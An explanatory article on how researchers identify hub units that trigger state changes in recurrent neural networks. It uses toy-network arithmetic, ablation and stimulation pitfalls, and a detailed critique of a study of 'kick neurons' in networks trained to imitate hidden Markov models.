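# Hub units in recurrent networks: finding the few units that control changes of state, and testing them by intervention

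## What a hub unit is, and what shows that it causes a change of state

In a recurrent network, units feed back on one another, so the network's activity at one moment depends on its activity the moment before. Brains are recurrent networks of neurons, and engineers build artificial ones to process sequences such as text or sensor readings. Many of these networks stay in one pattern of activity, or state, for a while and then move to another. For example, a nerve circuit may go from rest to driving rhythmic leg movement, and an artificial network may go from holding one item in memory to holding another. In some networks, a few units strongly influence these changes. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call such units hubs, though they use the word in several senses. They usually identify hubs from the wiring or from recorded activity, but to find out whether a hub controls anything,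 they have to interfere with it and check whether the network still changes state.

### The update rule and lasting states

The behaviour of an artificial recurrent network follows from one equation, its update rule:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, the list of all units' activities at step $t$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the weight matrix $W$ is the strength with which unit $j$ drives unit $i$, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The outside input $x_t$ has its own weights, $U$, and $f$ is a function that acts on each unit separately. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, use this rule in networks of 50 to 200 units, with an $f$ that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Durstewitz, Huys and Koppe (2018), in *Psychiatric Illnesses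 as Disorders of Network Dynamics*, add a term that makes each unit keep a fraction of its previous value, as a neuron's membrane voltage does.

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update rule maps onto itself, so a network placed there stays there. It is stable if nearby states converge on it and unstable if they move away from it in at least one direction. The basin of attraction of a stable fixed point is the set of all states that end up there. Durstewitz and colleagues illustrate this with two units, each of which excites itself with weight 0.36 and inhibits the other with weight −0.36. The pair has two stable fixed points, with an unstable one between them. A brief pulse to unit 1 moves the network across the boundary between the basins, and unit 1 stays highly active after the pulse ends.

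*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) defines the smallest push that can switch a network from one stable fixed point to another as the straight-line distance from the first point to the basin of the second. But a switch doesn't always need a push from a particular unit. When Durstewitz and colleagues slightly changed the weights of their network, the two fixed points moved closer together, the basins became shallower, and random noise was enough to make the network switch back and forth. So a change of state is not by itself evidence that a network contains a unit that controls such changes.

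Strict fixed points are also too narrow for describing many trained networks. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) therefore also counts "slow points", states at which the network still moves, but very little. Near such a point, a matrix that multiplies any small displacement approximates the update rule. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than 1 in size, some displacements grow and the state moves away from the point; if it is below 1, all displacements eventually shrink. Without input, the networks of Torre and colleagues have only one fixed point. Under random input, their activity circulates through slow regions, where it lingers, and a few "kick neurons" start the quick moves between them. It is therefore safest to define a lasting state as a pattern of activity that the network keeps up for many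 steps, whether or not a fixed point underlies it. A state transition is a move of the whole network from one lasting pattern to another.

### A network of four units

A network small enough to work by hand shows what it means for one unit to control a transition. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and it is on at the next step if its total input exceeds 0.5. Units A and B each excite themselves. Unit K is a switch, and an outside pulse of size 1 turns it on. Unit R has a constant outside input that keeps it on all the time. The weights are:

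| | from A | from B | from K | from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **to A** | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.1 |
| **to B** | 0 | 1 | +2 | 0.1 |
| **to K** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **to R** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Start with A on and B off. With no pulse, A receives 1 from itself and 0.1 from R, which makes 1.1, so it stays on. B and K receive 0.1 each and stay off. This is a fixed point, and by the same arithmetic so is the state with B on and A off. (Both on and both off are fixed points too, because A and B do not inhibit each other.) Now send one pulse to K:

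| Step | Input to A | Input to B | Input to K | Units on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | A, R |
| 1, pulse arrives | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | A, K, R |
| 2 | 1 − 2 + 0.1 = −0.9 | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 0.1 | B, R |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.1 | B, R |

The network has moved from A to B, and it stays in B although K is off again. If an experimenter holds K at zero while the pulse arrives, A still receives 1.1 and the network does not change state. Holding R at zero instead changes the inputs at step 2 from −0.9 and 2.1 to −1 and 2, but every unit is on the same side of its threshold as before, so the network moves to B at the same time as before.

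We can test all four units this way, starting from the state with A on. Forcing K on for a single step takes the network to B, even without a pulse. Forcing B on leaves both A and B on, forcing A off leaves neither on, and turning R off for a step changes nothing. K is the only unit whose change alone moves the network into B's basin. But K can switch the network only from A to B. If B is already on, a pulse to K leaves it on, and no single unit here can return the network to A.

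### Structural, functional and causal hubs

R has three outgoing connections and K has two. Whoever looked for the controlling unit by counting connections would pick the wrong one.

A structural hub is a unit with unusually many or unusually strong connections. The simplest measure, as *Uncovering the Transcriptional Correlates of Hub Connectivity in Neural Networks* notes, is degree, the number of connections. R is the hub of the toy network by degree, but K is the hub if we add up the sizes of the outgoing weights (4 against 0.3). The choice of measure can therefore change which unit is the hub even when the wiring is fully known. The cut-off is also a choice. *Neurons embedded in loop‐like motifs act as central hubs for brain‐wide integration* describes a rule that counts a neuron as a hub if it has more than half of all possible connections. This rule finds no hubs in a sparsely connected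 network and can count every neuron as a hub in a very dense one.

A functional hub is a unit whose activity correlates with that of unusually many other units, or reliably precedes theirs. Researchers can find one from recordings alone, without knowing the wiring. They correlate the activity of every pair of units, treat the resulting table as a network, and apply the measures they would use for wiring. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2024) treats correlations between the units of trained artificial networks this way. *Deriving functional network topology from in vivo two-photon calcium imaging*, a study of the mouse motor cortex, called a neuron a hub if it was in the top 10% on each of three rankings: its number of links, its links to well-linked neurons, and how often it lay on the shortest path between others. Because every network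 has a top 10% on each ranking, this criterion can identify hubs even in a network where no neuron is special.

A causal hub is a unit, such as K, whose manipulation changes the network's behaviour far more than the same manipulation of a typical unit. Wiring and correlation can suggest which units are hubs, but they cannot confirm it. R is not a hub, however many connections it has, because their weights are too small to push any unit over its threshold. A unit with strong connections may not be a hub either, if it is silent when the transition takes place. To see why correlation is not enough, suppose the pulse that turns on K also turns on a unit L, which sends no connections to anything. L is on just before every move from A to B, so in a recording it would predict the move as well as K does, but silencing it has no effect.

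These failures also occur in larger networks. Luccioli, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2014), in *Clique of Functional Hubs Orchestrates Population Bursts in Developmentally Regulated Neural Networks*, simulated a network of excitatory neurons that fires in bursts. Deleting one of the best-connected neurons had no significant effect on the bursts, but deleting any one of four other neurons stopped them. These four had fewer connections than average and reliably fired before most other neurons. However, the model was designed to make well-connected neurons hard to excite, and connection counts predict the effects of removal better in some other networks. In the detailed cortical simulation of *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics*, removing structural hubs reduced synchrony, firing rate and the number of bursts more than removing random cells did. *Uncovering the Transcriptional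 Correlates of Hub Connectivity* also cites experiments in living animals in which a brain region's centrality in the network correlated with the effect of inactivating it. Connection counts are therefore useful, but how useful differs from network to network, and only an intervention can determine that.

### Lesion, silencing and stimulation

A lesion, which machine-learning papers often call ablation, permanently removes a unit or a connection. Silencing holds a unit's activity at an uninformative value for a chosen time, and stimulation raises the activity by adding an input or multiplying the unit's output. Artificial networks are convenient for these interventions because, as Tanner and colleagues point out, the experimenter has access to everything in them and can damage them without ethical concerns. Unlike a permanent lesion, silencing can show when a unit matters. In the toy network,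 holding K at zero has an effect only at the step when the pulse arrives, which shows that K starts the transition but does not help maintain the state that follows.

It isn't obvious which replacement values are uninformative. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list the usual options: zero, the unit's mean activity, or the value the unit had on another, randomly chosen input. All of them delete the unit's information about the present input. They can also cause what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the replacement value acts as a signal and makes the rest of the network respond as though it had received a different input, or in a way it never has before.

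In the toy network, silencing K at its mean can itself cause a change of state. Suppose that K was on in one step out of three during the recordings, and that an experimenter "silences" it at its mean of 1/3 while A is on. A then receives 1 − 0.67 + 0.1 = 0.43 and turns off, while B receives 0.67 + 0.1 = 0.77 and turns on. A value from another trial has the same defect if a pulse arrived in that trial. Zero is the right choice for K because K normally rests at zero, but units in some other networks have a different resting value.

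To measure how much spoofing adds to the damage, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage, and took that damage as the best estimate of the effect of deletion alone. They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a task in which it has to name the right person at the end of a sentence. For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a value from another input. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component therefore came from the value put in its place. GPT-2 is not a recurrent network and the exact figures will not carry over, but the problem arises wherever one unit's output is another unit's input. The mean does not always do less damage than zero. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports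 significantly less damage from zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to take the replacement activation from a run that differs from the current one only in the feature under study. For a supposed switch unit, that would be a run in which the network did not change state.

### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour, given the rest of the network. Lesions and silencing test necessity, and stimulation tests sufficiency. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains this distinction for experiments on the auditory cortex. K passes both tests. B is necessary for the move from A to B, but only because the move is defined as ending with B on. B is not sufficient, because forcing it on leaves A on as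 well. Silencing alone therefore can't show whether a unit causes the change of state or is just part of the new state.

Suppose the network also has a copy of K, called K2, with the same connections and the same outside pulse. When both are on, A receives 1 − 4 + 0.1 = −2.9 and B receives 4.1, and the network moves to B. If either one is silenced, the inputs return to −0.9 and 2.1, as in the original network, and the network still moves to B. The move fails only if both are silenced. This is called redundancy, which means that several units can do the same job, so losing one changes little. Because each copy is sufficient but not necessary for the move, an experimenter who silenced the units one at a time would conclude that the network has no switch.

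Different weights reverse this pattern. If K and K2 each send −0.4 to A and +0.3 to B, either one alone leaves A at 0.7 and B at 0.4, so the network does not switch. Together they bring A down to 0.3 and B up to 0.7, and the network switches. Each unit is now necessary for the switch but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the earlier arrangement as an OR gate and this one as an AND gate, and warn that running only one kind of test will miss parts of one gate or the other.

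Real nervous systems contain many OR gates. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentally repeated ventral nerve cord circuits drive different leg rubbing behaviors*, found six neurons in the fruit fly, one for each leg, that make the fly rub its legs together when activated by light, even if it has been decapitated. Flies with these neurons silenced still rub their legs in response to touch or dust, so other circuits must also be able to drive the behaviour. It is not known whether the six neurons are active when a fly grooms spontaneously, so they may be one of several normal routes to the behaviour or only a place where an experimenter can trigger it.

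Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found the same pattern in an artificial network, though again not a recurrent one. They trained a classifier to recognise machine-written text from the 9,216 activity values of a language model, and picked out the 53 to 92 most informative values. Replacing these values in a human-written text with those from a machine-written text changed the classification far more often than replacing randomly chosen values did. Setting them to their means lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, which is within the noise. Thousands of other values carried the same information.

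Language models contain backup components that become active only when another component fails, and these may compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. A careful experimenter can still detect the remaining 30%, but this is much smaller than the silenced component's normal effect.

A negative result from silencing is therefore weak evidence. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* argues that if an animal manages without a brain area, the area is dispensable under the conditions of that experiment but may still matter under others. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* goes further and concludes that some behaviours may have no area that is both necessary and sufficient, because different systems can produce the same outcome. The obvious remedy is to silence units in combination, but *Systematic perturbation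 of an artificial neural network* notes that most experiments perturb one element at a time. The number of combinations doubles with every added unit, and even with results for all of them, the experimenter still needs a rule, such as the Shapley value, for dividing the credit among the units.

### Control units

If the network is fragile enough, silencing almost any unit might stop the transition. The effect of silencing a candidate is therefore informative only when compared with the effect of silencing similar units in the same way.

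Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this comparison into their definition of necessity. They remove a set of components that supposedly carries out a task in a language model. Then they remove a control set, drawn at random from the remaining components and matched in size and in the types of component, and compute

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the proposed set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

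In the toy network, accuracy is the share of pulses that move the network from A to B, and R is the control. K scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1 in the original network and (1 − 1)/1 = 0 after K2 is added. R is a demanding control in terms of activity, because it is on at every step and silencing it removes far more activity than silencing K does, but it is a very lenient control in terms of connection strength. Choosing which property of the control to match is a judgement that can determine the result.

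Controls can also show that an effect that looks negligible is meaningful. When Blicharz and Grunwald copied their selected values from texts by GPT-4, only 1.23% of verdicts changed. Copying random sets of the same size changed 0.08%, so the selected values were about sixteen times as effective. The absolute figure was low mostly because so few values were replaced.

A comparison with matched units is not enough if the candidate unit matters for everything the network does. Li and Subramani found sets of attention heads and processing blocks that were necessary, by their formula, for most of the six tasks they studied. Yet removing a task's own set reduced performance on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set, or 5.4 points more with a different method of finding the sets, so the components were important but not specific to a task. For a supposed switch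 unit, we therefore also need to know what else fails without it. With K at zero, the toy network can still stay in A or B indefinitely and loses only the ability to move between them. If removing a unit silenced the whole network, that would also stop every transition, but it would be a mistake to call the unit a switch.

### Forced values and unnatural states

Stimulation can also mislead, because it can make a unit cause a switch that the unit doesn't normally affect. In the undisturbed network, R never sends more than 0.1 to any unit and has no part in the switch from A to B. But if an experimenter multiplies R's output by ten for one step while A is on, R sends 1 to each of A, B and K, and all three are on at the next step. K then turns A off, and the network ends up in B. The experimenter could truthfully report that stimulating R is sufficient to move the network from A to B, even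 though R's normal activity never turns K on. Multiplying R's output by four also takes it outside its normal range, but this has no effect because 0.4 is still below the threshold.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such excursions are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of a two-unit network fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge, but combining the first unit's value from $(r, 0)$ with the second unit's value from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and outside the disc. Such combinations eventually fall outside every shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. A value that is normal for one unit can therefore be abnormal in combination with the other units' values, whether the intervention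 stimulates the unit or silences it with a borrowed value.

According to Grant and colleagues, a departure from the natural states is harmless if the rest of the network responds as it would have anyway, as it does with the fourfold boost to R. A departure is "pernicious" if it recruits hidden pathways, which is especially problematic when a hidden pathway produces the behaviour the experimenter predicted. Luccioli and colleagues found something similar in their simulated network. Stimulating their best-connected neurons did increase the bursting, but only when the added current lifted those neurons above a firing threshold that they normally stay well below.

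Varying the strength of the stimulus is a partial safeguard. *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* reports that activating a group of dopamine neurons in flies had an unexpected aversive effect, which might have occurred because the light drove them too hard. The effect persisted at very low light intensities and with pulsed light, which makes that explanation less likely. The effect could still occur because the light activates the whole group at once, which natural stimuli may never do.

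Some evidence also suggests that a brain can respond to artificial stimulation with its own patterns of activity. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) made cells in the mouse hippocampus sensitive to light if they had been active while the animal learned to avoid part of an arena. Under light, the mice avoided the corresponding part of a neutral arena, so the stimulation was sufficient to bring out the memory. In other mice, recordings during light stimulation on a running track showed little sign of an imposed pattern. Cells kept their preferred locations, and pairs of cells largely kept their usual tendency to fire together. Firing increased in 22% of the light-sensitive cells and 19% of the rest. These results reduce the concern that stimulation produces unnatural states, but they also make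 it harder to attribute the effect to the chosen cells, which were hardly more likely to respond than their neighbours.

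## Six units that trigger state changes in a network trained to imitate a hidden Markov model

Torre and colleagues trained networks and then looked for switches in them, whereas the switch K in the four-unit network was written in by hand. Their networks had to change from one mode of output to another at random moments, with no outside signal to time the change. In the network they analyzed most thoroughly, six of the 150 units start the changes, three for each direction. Silencing these "kick neurons" keeps the network in its current mode.

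### The hidden Markov model and the training

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves among a few hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It also emits a symbol at each step, and the hidden state determines how likely each symbol is. An observer sees the symbols and has to infer the states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) defines a slightly more general kind, in which a single table gives the joint probability of emitting a symbol and moving to a given state, but here the two sets of probabilities are separate. Neuroscientists use these models to divide recordings of animal behaviour into recurring motifs. Discrete states are hard to reconcile with the view of a brain as a network whose activity varies continuously, and Torre and colleagues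 wanted to know how such a network could produce discrete, random switches.

Their simplest model has two states and three symbols:

| | Stays | Moves to the other state | Emits 1 | Emits 2 | Emits 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **State 2** | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A typical sequence is a run of 1s, then a run of 3s, with a rare 2 in either. The chance of leaving a state is 5% at every step, however long the visit has lasted, so visits average 20 steps but vary widely in length. About 40% end within ten steps, and about 13% last longer than 40.

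Chains of three, four and five states fill in the range between these two extremes. A middle state emits a mix of 1s and 3s, and the process can move only to a neighbouring state. The chance of running from one end to the other in the fewest steps is always 5%, so longer chains need a higher probability for each move. In the chain of five, a middle state moves to each neighbour with probability 0.47, so it lasts barely more than one step on average. The last two models are a ring of four states and a set of three in which each state can lead to either of the others.

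The networks trained to imitate these models follow the update rule from the previous section, with ReLU as $f$, which sets negative values to zero. The rule is deterministic, so the randomness comes from the input. At every step the network receives fresh random numbers from a bell curve, 100 of them in the networks analysed. Three weighted sums of the units' activities give scores for the three symbols, and a random draw picks one symbol, favouring high scores. (During training, a smoothed version of this draw, the Gumbel-softmax, lets the error be traced back to the weights.) *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* studies the converse task, in which the network receives the symbols and must infer the state. On that task, networks with no threshold in their recurrent part come close to the best possible predictions.

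Torre and colleagues measure training error with the Sinkhorn divergence, which compares whole batches of sequences, because the usual step-by-step comparison doesn't work here. Suppose half of the target sequences are 1111 and the other half 3333. A network that produces both in equal numbers is perfect, but if each of its sequences were compared with a randomly chosen target, half of the symbols would be counted as wrong. The Sinkhorn divergence is based on the pairing of generated and target sequences that makes the total distance smallest, so 1111 is paired with 1111 and the error is zero. It also allows a sequence to be matched partly with each of several others, which makes the search for a pairing fast, and smooth enough for training.

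Each network learned from 30,000 sequences, which were 100 steps long for the two-state model and 30 or 40 for the others. Training took between 5 and 20 minutes on one graphics card. The networks matched their models on four statistics: the distance between sequences after pairing, how often each symbol follows another, how often each symbol appears overall, and how often the output changes. Measured by distance, the networks' sequences were about as close to the model's as two batches of the model's own sequences were to each other.

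### Orbits that only noise can sustain

Without input, the trained network has only one fixed point. The more obvious design would have one stable fixed point per hidden state, with noise moving the network between them, as in the bistable pair of Durstewitz and colleagues.

If the network has only one fixed point, it must be the state in which every unit is at zero. The update rule has no constant term, so a network at zero stays there. Multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by any positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so any nonzero fixed point could be scaled to give others. The network therefore has no memory of its current mode once the noise stops. Noise both triggers the switches and sustains the activity between them.

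With noise, the random input pushes the activity away from the fixed point and the recurrent weights pull it back. Together they produce a closed orbit that the network travels in only one direction. To map the slow and fast regions along the orbit, Torre and colleagues started many short runs from each location and counted the steps until a different symbol had the highest score. The average count is the location's residency time. They also counted how often the leading score switched between rising and falling before this change, and in how many directions a small displacement grew instead of shrinking.

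| Zone | Residency time | Reversals of the leading score | Small displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 steps | about 5 to 20 | nearly all shrink |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 steps | about 2 to 4 | a few directions grow |
| Transition | under 2 steps | fewer than 1 | the flow is directed towards the next cluster |

The network wanders back and forth within a cluster. Just downstream is a kick-zone, where it becomes unstable in a few directions, and beyond that it moves almost deterministically to the next cluster. A test supports this division. Thirty runs started from the same point, with noise that was identical, partly redrawn or fully independent between runs. Runs from a transition region stayed close together even with independent noise. Runs from a cluster spread out, and some crossed the kick-zone while others fell back. Noise therefore determines when the network leaves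 a cluster but has little influence on its path afterward.

The clusters don't correspond one to one to the hidden states. Networks trained on the chains of three, four and five states still have only two slow regions. They produce the intermediate mixtures by changing how the output weights line up with the orbit. Networks trained on the fully connected and ring models have several orbits, each joining a pair of slow regions.

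The orbits also appear suddenly during training. Each network first settles on a single fixed point, passes through a short unstable phase, and then begins to circulate. The error drops for a second time just as the circulation begins.

### How the wiring turns noise into a push

The two-state network has a forward triplet of kick neurons for moves from cluster A to cluster B, and a return triplet for moves from B to A. Units in the same triplet excite one another and inhibit those in the other triplet. The network also has two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, which Torre and colleagues call noise-integrating populations. Each population excites itself and one triplet, and inhibits the other population and the other triplet.

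While the network is in state A, inhibition keeps the total input to the forward triplet far below zero, so its ReLU units output zero. Meanwhile, the two populations accumulate noise. Each population excites itself, so a random increase in its activity doesn't fade at once, and it inhibits the other, so the same increase lowers the other's activity. When the forward population's activity has risen enough, it raises the forward triplet's input to the threshold. The three units then begin to excite one another and shut down the return triplet, and the network moves to state B.

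Some invented numbers show why the change is sudden. Suppose inhibition contributes −1 to each forward unit, the forward population passes on the sum of its noise, and each of the three units connects to each of the other two with a weight of 0.6. Once the three are active, each receives 1.2 times their common output from the previous step.

| Step | New noise | Accumulated noise | Total input to each kick neuron | Output of each |
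|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.89 | 0.99 |

For four steps the accumulated noise has no effect on the rest of the network. At step 5 it exceeds the threshold by a tenth, and the triplet's output then grows tenfold without further noise. This is why the transition starts at a random time but then proceeds deterministically. In the real network the growth also weakens the inhibition, which should make the push even sharper.

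The threshold also matters because noise that averages zero can still raise the average output of a unit whose input is near it. There, ReLU cuts off the downward fluctuations and lets the upward ones through. Far from the threshold, the noise doesn't change the average output. If the noise is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal chance, a unit with a steady input of 0.5 puts out 0.8 or 0.2, which averages 0.5, the same as without noise. A unit at −0.5 puts out 0 either way. But a unit at −0.1 puts out 0.2 half of the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.1, although its average input is negative.

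Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found the same effect in networks trained on quite different tasks, including computing a sine and navigating a maze. Their networks performed best with about as much noise as they had in training, and removing it made them worse because the weights had adjusted to the average push it supplied. This dependence disappeared when the noise entered after the threshold function instead of before it. In Torre and colleagues' networks the noise enters before, so this step of the mechanism has good independent support.

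### Picking out the six

Torre and colleagues first used activity to find the kick neurons. Counting connections would not have helped. Training adjusts all 150 by 150 weights, so practically every unit connects to every other. The team coloured each point of the orbit by the total input to one unit, before the threshold, and found six units with an unusual profile: strongly negative in a cluster, close to zero in the kick-zone, and positive during one of the two transitions. They give no numerical cut-off for this profile.

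The second line of evidence is a calculation of where the variance of the noise has its effect. A small random disturbance $dh^{(1)}$ of the hidden state averages zero, so to first order the noise achieves nothing. Its square doesn't average zero. The textbook second-order term needs the second derivative of $f$, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. The paper therefore uses a substitute:

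$$dh^{(2)}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(dh^{(1)}_k\right)^2 \odot f_k \cdot M_{t,k}$$

Here $f_k$ is 1 for each unit whose total input at step $k$ is below zero and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. The matrix $M_{t,k}$ carries the result forward through the recurrent weights to step $t$. The sum covers 10 steps and is averaged over 100 runs. The kick neurons are among the units with the largest values.

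The six units are among the top entries of the vector, but other units are there too. The substitute is also rather crude, since it treats a unit at −5 like a unit at −0.05, although a small disturbance can activate only the second. The vector therefore supports the choice of these six units but could hardly have produced it alone. The weights are the third line of evidence, and the most persuasive one before any intervention. The units with the right profile turned out to excite and inhibit one another in exactly the pattern that a pair of opposing triggers would need.

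### Silencing and doubling

To test the circuit, Torre and colleagues multiplied either the kick neurons' activity or the noise drive these neurons receive from their integrating population by a factor $\mu$. They started runs in both clusters and followed them for 60 steps, alongside undisturbed runs with the same starting points and noise.

With $\mu = 0$ on the kick neurons, the network stayed in its cluster. Cutting the noise drive had the same effect, which fits the claim that the triplet passes on noise gathered elsewhere. With $\mu = 2$, the network still switched but overshot the opposite cluster. As a control, applying the manipulation to units outside the integrating populations did not stop the switching.

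In the two-state model, a visit lasts 60 steps or more about 5% of the time by chance, so a single trapped run would prove little. The paired undisturbed runs make the evidence stronger because they show that the same noise did move the intact network to a new state. The paper plots the trajectories but does not count how many runs stayed trapped.

The interventions also left a mark on the network's eigenvalues. In a ReLU network, the matrix that approximates the update rule for small displacements is simply the table of recurrent weights with the silent units struck out. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that displacements rotate, and if the pair's size is exactly 1 the rotation neither grows nor dies away. A pair that turned the state by 9 degrees per step, for instance, would bring it round in 40 steps, the average length of a full cycle in the two-state model. Torre and colleagues map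 the eigenvalues so that size 1 becomes the imaginary axis, and count the "critical" pairs. (They print the map as $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ and say that shrinking directions get negative values. An eigenvalue of 0.5 actually gives +3, so there is probably a sign missing.)

Silencing the kick neurons made the critical pairs disappear, but doubling the neurons' activity didn't change the number of pairs. The loss of the pairs explains why the silenced network stays put. Without them, nothing carries the activity around the orbit, and it falls back towards a single resting point. This isn't a second, independent test, though, because silencing a unit removes it from the matrix by definition, and if the rotation depends on the kick neurons, the pairs must disappear. To show that the kick neurons are special in this respect, one would have to remove other units with equally large weights and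 find that the pairs remain.

This is good evidence that each triplet is necessary as a group, but it leaves several gaps in the case that the six units are causal hubs.

The first open question is whether any single kick neuron is necessary, since the reported interventions act on whole triplets. In the invented example above, the answer depends on the size of the weights, even when their signs stay the same. With one of the three units silenced, each remaining unit receives only 0.6 times the other's output, and their activity levels off at 0.25 instead of continuing to grow. Every unit would then be necessary, as in an AND gate. But if the weights were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the activity of the two remaining units would grow exactly as the intact triplet's does in the table, and silencing one unit at a time would not reveal the units' role.

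Silencing a triplet for the whole run also removes more than the trigger for the transition. According to the appendix, each triplet is strongly negative in one of the two clusters, turns positive during the transition, and stays positive in the cluster where the network arrives, although the main text suggests that the kick neurons fire only during the transition. A triplet is therefore also part of the new state, like unit B in the four-unit network, and silencing it removes that part too. The trapped runs still support the triplet's role as a trigger, since the network stays in the old cluster instead of leaving and falling back. Silencing a triplet only inside the kick-zone, and in a separate test only after arrival, would settle whether the network is trapped by losing the trigger or by losing part of the new state.

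Whether activity in the kick neurons is sufficient to trigger a change of state is untested. A kick neuron's output is zero while the network rests in the cluster that the neuron will push it out of, so doubling that output has no effect. Doubling can only strengthen a push that has already begun, which matches the overshoot. A test of sufficiency would add a constant input to one triplet while the network is in the middle of a cluster, and check whether the network leaves at once. Given the wiring, it very probably would.

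The control is the weakest part of the experiment. It shows that manipulating units outside the integrating populations leaves the kick neurons' noise drive intact, but it doesn't compare the kick neurons with other triplets of similar activity or total weight. It is also unclear how many control units there were. The wording could mean that each population has about 70 members, in which case only about four of the 150 units lie outside the circuit.

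### Is it self-induced stochastic resonance?

Torre and colleagues compare the mechanism to a known effect called self-induced stochastic resonance. *Self-induced stochastic resonance in excitable systems* (Muratov, Vanden-Eijnden and E, 2005) showed that very weak noise can make certain excitable systems with a fast and a slow variable oscillate almost periodically, although they would stay at rest without noise. In an excitable system, a small push dies away, but a slightly larger one sets off a large excursion that ends back at rest.

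Savaliya and Yamakou (2025), in *Self-induced stochastic resonance*, work through the standard example, a simplified neuron with a fast voltage and a slow recovery current. At any moment the voltage sits in one of two valleys with a barrier between them. Noise of strength $\sigma$ needs an average time of roughly

$$\tau \propto \exp\left(\frac{2\,\Delta U}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

to carry it over a barrier of height $\Delta U$. Meanwhile the recovery current drifts and slowly lowers the barrier. Take $\sigma^2 = 0.02$ and leave out the constant in front. At a barrier of 0.10 the expected wait is about 22,000 time units, at 0.05 it is about 150, and at 0.02 about 7. The wait collapses so steeply that the jump nearly always comes at the same point of the drift, namely where the expected wait has fallen to about the time the drift itself takes. After the jump, the same thing happens in the other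 valley. The noise is random, but the rhythm is regular.

The mechanism clearly resembles this effect: both involve a slow approach to a threshold and then a fast jump, with no periodic signal from outside. Torre and colleagues write in one place that their mechanism "bears resemblance" to the effect, but in their list of contributions they say they have shown that the mechanism "relies on" it. The analogy has four problems.

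*Stochastic periodic orbits in fast-slow systems with self-induced stochastic resonance* (2021) and Muratov and colleagues both attribute the jumps to noise on the fast part of the system. In the trained networks, the slow populations are instead supposed to accumulate the noise, and the fast units respond to the sum.

In the formula above, the strength of the noise changes the waiting time exponentially, but in the trained networks it can't change the timing of the switches if the published equations are complete. Doubling every noise value also doubles every activity and every score, by the doubling property of ReLU. The orbit grows, but the symbol with the highest score is the same at every step, so the switches come at the same moments. (By the same argument, the orbit's radius is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Torre and colleagues report that it grows linearly with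 the variance, but over most of the range they tested the two curves are hard to tell apart.) Constant terms would break this argument, but the paper's list of trained parameters includes none.

If the analogy held, switching would also be regular. Savaliya and Yamakou measure regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between events divided by their mean. It is close to 0 for regular events and 1 for completely random ones. For the lengths of visits to a state in the two-state hidden Markov model it is 0.97, so a network that switched regularly would imitate the model badly. Three of the four statistics used to judge the networks couldn't detect this, because a network that switched exactly every 20 steps would have the same symbol frequencies, one-step transitions and rate of change as the model. The fourth, the distance between whole sequences,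 could detect it, and the networks did well on that measure. Their switching is therefore probably much less regular than the paper's phrase "quasi-periodic" suggests.

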